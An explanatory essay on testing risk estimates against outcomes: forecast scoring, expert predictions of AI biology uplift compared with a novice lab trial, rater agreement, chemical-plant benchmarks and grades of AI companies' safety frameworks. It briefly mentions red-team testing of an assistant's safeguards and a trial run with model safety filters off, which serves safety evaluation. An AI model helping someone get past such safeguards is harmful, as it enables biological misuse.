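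To find out whether the estimates are accurate, researchers need to compare them with observed results rather than with the opinions of people or models. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing parts of a risk model with controlled trials, such as trials of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Before its next trial with novices, the company could record predictions of the outcome from its biologists and several simulated panels. If the simulated panels did better over a series of trials, the company would have a reason to prefer them for similar questions, even where they disagreed with the biologists. Such trials would not show how many people will try to cause a disaster, and the simulated panels have differed most from people and from one another on quantities of this kind.

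## Expert forecasts compared with what happened

Once the company with the chat assistant has run its next trial, it can compare the result with what its biologists and simulated panels predicted. Anyone can do the same with a forecast of something observable, such as a benchmark score or the number of ransomware attacks in a year. The comparison can reveal an error that every expert on a panel shares, which checking whether the experts agree would miss.

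### How to score a probability

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each event, the scorer writes the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, sets *o* to 1 if the event happened and to 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all *N* events:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. In this example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict three events for the coming year.

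| Event | Happened? | Ana | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model passes a virology test | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The company's trial finds uplift above 10 points | No | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Someone publishes a way around the assistant's safeguards | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.07 | | 0.14 |

Ana has the better score, although Ben did better on the last event. Because errors are squared, an error of 90 percentage points adds 81 times as much to the score as an error of 10. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

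Three events are too few to show who is the better forecaster. If the rival's model had failed the test, Ana would have scored 0.34 and Ben 0.21. A single outcome is even weaker evidence about calibration. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, three in ten don't happen, so one failure is unremarkable. One event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

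Longer series of forecasts can also mislead if the scorer summarises them badly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares AI models with ten expert forecasters hired by the forecasting site Metaculus. It reports the experts' median Brier score over 157 questions, 0.0225, which looks far better than the 0.1352 it gives for OpenAI's o3 model. The experts' mean score was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's if o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores normally are. The median and mean differ so much because the experts were within 15 percentage points of the outcome on half of the questions but badly wrong on some of the others.

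### When AI would match the virologists

For the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

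The participants then gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume another event has happened. If AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments, the median expert's estimate of the risk rose to 1.5%. If AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had safeguards that were hard to get around and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

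In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median participant did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then tested existing models and found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025. According to the paper, AI had probably also reached another of the study's 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

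These results count against the forecast of timing but don't refute it, because a median date of 2030 or later allows for an earlier arrival. Still, a developer that had relied on the median date to plan its safeguards would have been at least five years late. The results also fit a pattern of underestimating AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, participants underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, two of which tested mathematics and general knowledge. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

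The risk figures remain untested. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance if the risk is 0.3% and a 98.5% chance if it is 1.5%, so the absence of an epidemic in 2028 would barely help to show which figure is more accurate. The error about timing does not show that the risk figures are too low, because an expert who underestimated AI's scores on written tests may also have overestimated how much those scores matter in a laboratory.

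The forecasts can be checked against each other before 2028. AI has met the condition, so anyone who stood by the conditional forecast should now put the risk at about 1.5%. But when the institute asked a later panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was still 0.3%. The panels' membership differed, so individual forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent. People may also react more strongly to a capability they are told to imagine than to the same capability once it exists.

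### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The later panel predicted the results of a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to have internet access alone and 77 to have internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

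The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered the main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later.

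Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

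*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the trial's results were known. The table shows each group's median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks, and the figures the trial's designers used to plan it. The last column is the difference between the two medians.

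| Source of the figure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% | – |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the same ranking appeared in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data. Parry and colleagues also scored every forecaster on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance of having no virologists in the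 top 15. This is fairly strong evidence that the virologists forecast this trial less accurately, but all 12 questions were about the same 153 novices.

The virologists' forecasts seem more accurate than the superforecasters' on the relative increase in success due to AI. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives an increase of 32% for the core tasks, almost the same as the virologists' figure, though its interval includes a doubling. The virologists' main error was expecting far too many novices to succeed, with or without AI.

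#### How strongly the trial contradicts the forecasts

Because so few people succeeded, the trial is stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%. The whole panel's forecast of 27% is much less plausible. The panel's median forecast of 12% for the internet group, which had no AI, could be right, because at that rate the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%.

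A rough 95% interval for the gain from AI is −10 to +7 percentage points, and all the forecast gains in the table fall outside it. However, Hong and colleagues' interval for the ratio between the success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio implied by the forecasts. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large gain in percentage points, but it does not rule out that AI doubled a very small chance of success.

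The designers' own failed forecast is partly to blame. Pilot tests and expert advice had led them to expect that novices would find the tasks easier than they did. They had planned for about 150 participants because that would give a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

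### What the forecasters did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk of a deliberate or accidental human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best.

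These changes are small next to the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Among the 15 most accurate, who were about equally good at predicting what novices can do in a laboratory, the corresponding figures were 0.01% and 0.725%, which still differ by a factor of more than 70. Most of their disagreement must come from other parts of the path to harm, and no trial of this kind would settle it.

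Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 gave different results. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded. These answers show that the forecasters considered the trial relevant, but they seem inconsistent with the earlier forecasts. Before the forecasters knew the results, their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, yet their median risk estimate was only 0.3%. Medians can conflict, though, even if each person's answers are consistent.

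After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only five successes would fall in that range. The range shows how much the forecasters' central predictions differed, not how sure each forecaster was. Still, the forecasters seem to have moved their predictions very close to a result that one or two lucky participants could have changed.

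There is now reason to expect a higher figure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials for assembling DNA, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped most of them. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. If a repeat trial finds much more uplift, the forecasters will have both overestimated and underestimated it within about a year.

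### When expertise improves a forecast

Knowing a subject did not guarantee a good forecast in any of these cases. In their 2017 review, Rae and Alexander offer an explanation based on three things that could make an expert's forecast better than a lay person's: information others lack, an understanding of what causes the outcome, and general skill at projecting the past into the future.

Specialists have the greatest advantage when the outcome depends on a few well-understood causes within their field. An engineer can calculate whether a loaded structure will hold, and a fire specialist can model how an explosion will spread. Their advantage shrinks as more kinds of causes affect the outcome. Climate scientists can predict how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the temperature, but this does not equip them to predict how governments will respond.

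Experts need feedback to get better at forecasting, but they get little on major accidents. There are few similar events to learn from, and an engineer who estimates that a system will fail once in a million years never finds out whether the estimate was right. Even with feedback, experts may be only slightly more accurate than lay people. In one experiment that Rae and Alexander describe, this was true of insurance underwriters estimating death rates of a kind they dealt with at work. When experts have to go beyond what they know, they tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

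Rae and Alexander's evidence has gaps. One review they rely on examined eight studies that compared how experts and lay people judge risk, but none measured whose estimates were more accurate. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown that specialists forecast rare accidents well than to conclude that they cannot.

#### Why elaborate processing adds nothing

Researchers often try to make up for weak judgements with complicated calculations. Rae and Alexander cite a survey of more than thirty papers on accidents at sea that fed expert opinions into Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Most of the papers described the method as more objective or less biased, but none showed that it made the estimates more accurate.

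A calculation based on expert opinion cannot fill gaps in what the experts know. If none of them knows how often a ship's officer falls asleep on watch, a network that links tiredness to collisions will not provide that number. It will add an assumption about how the two are connected, which may also be wrong. The result can look more trustworthy than the opinions behind it because few readers can follow the steps.

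Some adjustments have improved forecasts when researchers compared them with known answers. In experiments, averaged probabilities matched reality better when analysts moved them towards 0% or 100%. Individual forecasters hedge because they know their own information is incomplete, and the average keeps that hedging even though the group as a whole knows more. Cooke's performance weights also did better than equal weights on most of the panels that Cooke and colleagues examined. Nobody has been able to compare the damage from AI-assisted ransomware that Murray and colleagues calculated with a known answer, so there is no evidence yet that their simulation made the total more accurate.

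#### How the review fares against the newer evidence

The virologists' poor forecasts can be read as supporting Rae and Alexander's review, even though the causes at work in a dish of cells are well understood. The virologists had to predict how many beginners would succeed within eight weeks without a teacher, which depends on how people learn, how they cope with bad advice and when they give up. A virologist who has only worked with trained or supervised students has had little feedback on such questions.

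The evidence on general forecasting skill is mixed. In 2017, Rae and Alexander could not rule out that superforecasters did well in tournaments because they followed politics closely, which would not have helped them predict a biology trial. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well overall on 38 questions with known outcomes. A habit of expecting little change could explain why superforecasters did best on the trial and worst on AI progress, in which case their advantage depends on whether the future resembles the past.

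*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) used a larger sample, comparing forecasts with results for 100 research projects. On average, people overestimated the effects of the treatments, as they did in Active Site's trial. Expertise in the field again did not make forecasts more accurate, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. But the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger, and some people were accurate across several studies. This suggests that a company should choose forecasters by their record instead of their credentials, and should adjust their predicted effects downward before relying on them.

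Experts underestimated how well AI would do on written tests but overestimated how well novices using it would do in a laboratory trial, so no single correction would have worked for both forecasts. If a company had responded to the test results by raising all its AI forecasts, its forecast for the trial would have been less accurate.

### Building the check into a framework

To check whether its threshold is too high before a biological disaster happens, a company can list earlier events on the path to one and ask experts to forecast them. For each event, its framework would record the exact question, the deadline, the forecasts, who will judge the result, which parameter depends on the forecast, and what the company will do if the forecast is wrong. The entries for the chat assistant might look like this.

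| Nearer event | Registered forecast | Action if the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a written test | Not before 2030 | Bring forward the date by which safeguards must be ready |
| Novices use the assistant in the next laboratory trial | 90% range for uplift: 5 to 20 points | Estimate uplift again and review the threshold |
| Testers try to get past the safeguards | 90% range: 200 to 2,000 hours of work | Estimate again how many people could get past them |

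The choice of event matters a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on written biology tests as those without. In Active Site's laboratory, novices with models did no better on the main measure than those without. A framework that tracked only written tests would have greatly overstated how much the models of 2025 could help a novice with laboratory work.

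Events closer to the harm take longer to observe. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an article by one of its co-authors from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The article proposes that developers keep benchmarking each release and that researchers run trials about twice a year to find out what the scores mean in practice. In the meantime, a company may release a model that turns out to be more dangerous than it thought, so the plan works only if the company can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

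The company should decide how it will react before it sees the results. Perfectly calibrated experts will miss one in ten of their 90% ranges, so a single miss is a reason to revise that parameter but not to dismiss the panel. If four or more results out of ten fall outside the ranges, the panel is almost certainly overconfident, because calibrated experts would do that badly only about 1.3% of the time. If exactly four do, and the experts' errors follow a bell curve, their ranges would have to be about twice as wide to contain 90% of the results. The company could then double the width of the same experts' ranges for parameters it cannot observe, assuming they are equally overconfident about those.

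Experts can also record in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk, as Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. METR recommends deciding beforehand which results would require new safeguards, and building those safeguards early because they take months to develop.

A failed forecast can also show that a parameter has the wrong form. The company set its threshold at an increase of 10 percentage points, and 36% of novices in its own trial finished the tasks without the assistant. If the tasks were as hard as Active Site's, only about 7% would finish without it. An assistant that doubled that success rate would add about 7 points and stay below the threshold, even though the doubling would matter to anyone worried about how many people could carry out an attack. The company could add a second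 threshold for the ratio between the two success rates, but it would need a far larger trial to measure that ratio well.

Uplift that is lower than experts predicted calls for more caution than uplift that is higher, because the company will be tempted to relax its safeguards. But 40% of the AI group in Active Site's trial never showed a model a picture of their work, and METR warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. Relaxing safeguards by mistake may contribute to a disaster, whereas keeping them too long loses some sales and frustrates some legitimate users. It would be reasonable to tighten safeguards after one bad result and to relax them only after several good ones with current models.

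Companies could also undermine the check by choosing easy questions. For example, a forecast that the assistant will score between 0% and 100% on next year's tests could never be wrong. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the events, judging the results and publishing every forecast, including those that proved wrong.

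## Repeat assessments of the same system or document

Checking a forecast of next year's trial means waiting for the result, but a second team can repeat an existing assessment immediately. Suppose two competent teams study the same records of the chat assistant, and one estimates its uplift at 4 percentage points while the other estimates 14. The company then knows that at least one estimate is wrong, even without knowing the true figure. If both teams estimate 4, they may still have made the same mistake.

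Repeat assessment works for any judgement that people can make separately, such as a risk estimate, a rating of an AI system's answers or a score for a company's safety framework. Engineers have also tried to reproduce published calculations of confidence in assurance arguments.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can mislead when most cases belong in one category. In this example, two reviewers sort the same 100 answers from the chat assistant.

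| | Second reviewer: acceptable | Second reviewer: dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: acceptable | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer: dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 84 answers. But each calls 90% of the answers acceptable, so even if they sorted at random at that rate, both would say "acceptable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "dangerous" 1% of the time. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

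kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here despite 84% agreement because the reviewers agreed on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called dangerous. If each reviewer had called half the answers dangerous, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappas from collections with different mixes of cases are therefore hard to compare.

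For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being scored:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

A value of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation comes from differences between the items and the rest from the raters and error. The value can be low because raters disagree widely, or because the items are so similar that even small disagreements outweigh the differences between them. Checking how many points the raters differ by helps distinguish these two cases.

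### Several teams, one chemical plant

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy coordinated a benchmark in which 11 teams analysed the risk of an ammonia store. The benchmark's aims included comparing methods and finding the origin and size of the uncertainties, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Under the plan, also in CORDIS, one team would run a risk program called SAFETI twice, once quickly with default settings and once in detail, and a Dutch ministry would make its own quick run. This would separate the effect of changing the team from that of changing the method.

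According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the 11 teams' results differed greatly, but the reasons could not be traced in enough detail. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory therefore coordinated a second exercise, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

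Seven teams analysed a real plant that stored ammonia in a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks. They received the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to one another's questions. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings to conceal its identity. Each team identified dangers with its own methods, and the group then agreed on 11 accidents for all the teams to assess. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The table shows how far apart their estimates were for five of the accidents, first with each team's own assumptions and then with common ones.

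| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest divided by lowest | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 600 |
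| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |

#### Which choices drove the estimates apart

The estimates for the 10-inch pipe show how the effects of ordinary assumptions can multiply. One team considered 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per metre per year. This gives 100 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Another team considered 900 metres in constant use and assumed twice the failure rate, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Of the roughly 8,000-fold difference, the length accounts for a factor of 9, the failure rate for 2 and the hours of use for 438. The highest estimate came from a team that considered only 10 metres but thought that damage from outside was the main danger.

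Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of this to the exercise, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff and the accident descriptions were ambiguous. They therefore had the teams recalculate using the same pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries. They report that most estimates were then within one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100), except for the truck's unloading arm. However, their figures show that estimates for the ship's unloading arm also still differed by a factor of about 600, and that those for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. Using common assumptions removed most of the disagreement about pipes but much less of the disagreement about other equipment.

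The outlying estimate for the truck's unloading arm came from a team that had split the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses dominated its result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But a truck can move while it is connected, and a team that leaves out a cause because it has no data implicitly gives it a probability of zero. Comparing the teams cannot show whether the outlier or the majority was closer to the truth.

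The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the concrete outer wall would hold it, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would break. Their estimates of how far a concentration lethal to 1% of people would reach ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. For a ruptured ship's tank, where scientific knowledge was weaker, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

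#### What the disagreement meant for decisions

The spread mattered less for deciding what to fix first, because most of the teams would have given an engineer similar advice. In their first estimates, all six teams ranked the rupture of the truck's tank lowest or second lowest, and four ranked the ship's unloading arm highest. The seventh team used no probabilities and instead counted how many independent failures would have to coincide. Because this count ignored how reliable each barrier was, the team ranked the rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely accidents.

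Town planners would have received less consistent advice. Under the Dutch rules of the time, the limit for new plants was a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for someone living at a given spot. The average distance from the plant at which the risk fell to this limit ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres across the five teams with comparable results, so the largest restricted area was about four times the smallest.

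Dutch rules also limited accidents that kill many people. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000. The teams all reached the same verdict, that the plant was unacceptable, because the organisers had placed an unrealistically dense population near it. With a tenth as many people there, the estimates might have run from about 2 to 200, and the teams would have disagreed about whether the plant was acceptable. Abrahamsson (2002) concludes in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* that comparing a result with a risk target is "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless the analysts describe the uncertainty.

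Analysts' own error margins may understate the uncertainty in their estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread of estimates between teams. A regulator who commissioned only one analysis would have seen only that team's narrow range.

#### The wider record

The Joint Research Centre later ran another exercise in Central and Eastern Europe, which Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini describe in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (2007). Rae and colleagues looked at the European benchmarks together and found differences of up to a factor of a million, and no studies that contradicted this finding. The lack of contradicting studies is limited evidence, however, because Goerlandt and colleagues found little research on the validity of such analyses.

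Researchers can sometimes find out which team is right about part of an analysis by comparing predictions with measurements. HSE (2022), Britain's workplace safety regulator, did this for predictions of how ammonia spreads. Predictions from one group of models varied by one to two orders of magnitude, but some agreed well with the measured concentrations.

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that assessors should define accidents precisely and state every assumption. Regulators can also supply the definitions. The *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks* sets out common accidents for planners in the European Union to use, and describes a trial in which eight teams applied them to two fictitious sites. Such standards should make results more alike, but every team that follows a standard will miss any danger it leaves out.

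### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

AI developers often rely on experts to rate a system's answers, both to train the system and to decide whether it is safe. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how well such experts agree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or an eating disorder, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising. The psychiatrists then rated each answer, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and whether the answer was clear about the limits of AI.

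The intraclass correlation for a single rater, pooled over all eight factors, was 0.269. For individual factors it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor under the guidelines the researchers used (below 0.40). Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure to 0.525. Reaching 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" in those guidelines, would take about nine similar raters. Agreement also varies in ordinary psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the current American diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

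The ratings differed most where a bad answer could do the most harm. The researchers measured this disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the ratings from their central value.

| Danger in the answer | Mean absolute deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforces hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supports suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supports self-harm | 0.566 |
| Encourages avoidance in anxiety | 0.492 |
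| Punishes behaviour related to attention deficit disorder | 0.461 |

The 0.14-point gap between the suicide and attention deficit answers was statistically significant but small. Disagreement was substantial throughout and somewhat worse for the most dangerous subjects.

#### Carelessness or different standards

Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%, whereas careless mistakes should go in both directions. The factor with the worst agreement, clarity about the limits of AI, explains part of this. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor, and said in an interview that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

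The interviews also showed broader differences. Rater A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the model could not know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

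The evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards is strong for the AI-limits factor but weaker for the rest. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards, and people who explain past choices can make them sound more systematic than they were. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study did not measure how often they would disagree with their own earlier ratings.

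The paper also contradicts itself about Rater C. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but interprets C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw more danger than the other raters did. If 5 is best, C saw very little danger, and C's strictness about disclaimers did not reflect general strictness. The paper's overall averages combine all eight factors, so they make sense only if 5 is best on every one.

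More specific questions could remove some of the disagreement. Raters would probably agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They might still disagree about whether an AI must always remind users that it is an AI, which is partly a dispute about values. But the developer would then know what they disagreed about, which an average score of 3 doesn't show.

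### Scores for companies' safety frameworks

Outside groups have begun to grade AI companies' safety frameworks, which involves similar judgements. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study that scored 12 companies on each of 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

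Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The score is 0% if the framework does not mention the criterion, 25% if it addresses it partially with few details, and 50% if it addresses it moderately but with important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 54%.

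One researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Such a review can catch slips, but it is not an independent repeat assessment, because the reviewers saw the first scores before forming their own opinions. The process produced no second set of scores from which to calculate a kappa or an intraclass correlation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, particularly about ambiguous wording.

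Given such disagreement, neighbouring positions in the table mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom is fairly secure. In a rough calculation that gives all 65 criteria equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 percentage points to a company's total. Three such changes could reverse the order of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), or of Anthropic and OpenAI (33%). Cohere would need nearly 70 such changes to draw level with Anthropic.

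G42's framework came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write it, so an independent second scorer would be especially useful there. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so others can check them. For a true repeat, a second team would need to score the frameworks before reading that reasoning.

#### Why another index gives a different order

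The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, which rates companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Stelling and colleagues report that the index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while their own scores put Meta slightly ahead. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

These differences are weak evidence that any rater was unreliable, because the raters assessed different things and both orders could be correct. The index and AI Lab Watch cover a company's wider safety work, including its research. Stelling and colleagues considered only what each framework commits the company to do. Meta's framework described possible paths to harm and monitoring after release more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

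Even if two teams agreed on all 780 scores, that would not show which company is safer. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, so a company could do well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold was far too high. The scores also don't show whether a company keeps its commitments. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

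### Finding flaws without knowing the true risk

Commissioning a second full analysis is expensive. A reviewer can instead search the existing one, at lower cost, for flaws that would make its result untrustworthy whatever the true risk is. Rae and colleagues provide a list of such flaws, which they call a maturity model because an assessment reaches a level only when it is free of all the flaws at the levels below.

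| Level | State of the assessment | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1, unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct what the analysts did | The report does not state the system's boundary, or which version of the design the analysts used |
| 2, invalid | Errors in the analysis outweigh the uncertainty under study | Analysts ignore human error, use different assumptions in different places, or get a result that exactly meets the target |
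| 3, valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as the uncertainty under study | Analysts use old data without asking whether they still apply, or collect expert opinions carelessly |
| 4 | Most remaining uncertainty comes from the data and the state of science | – |

Reviewers can use the order to decide where to start. If a report on the chat assistant does not identify the version that the novices used, there is little point in debating whether the trial had enough participants. Correcting a second-level flaw is likely to reveal further serious problems, whereas analysts can probably correct third-level flaws one by one.

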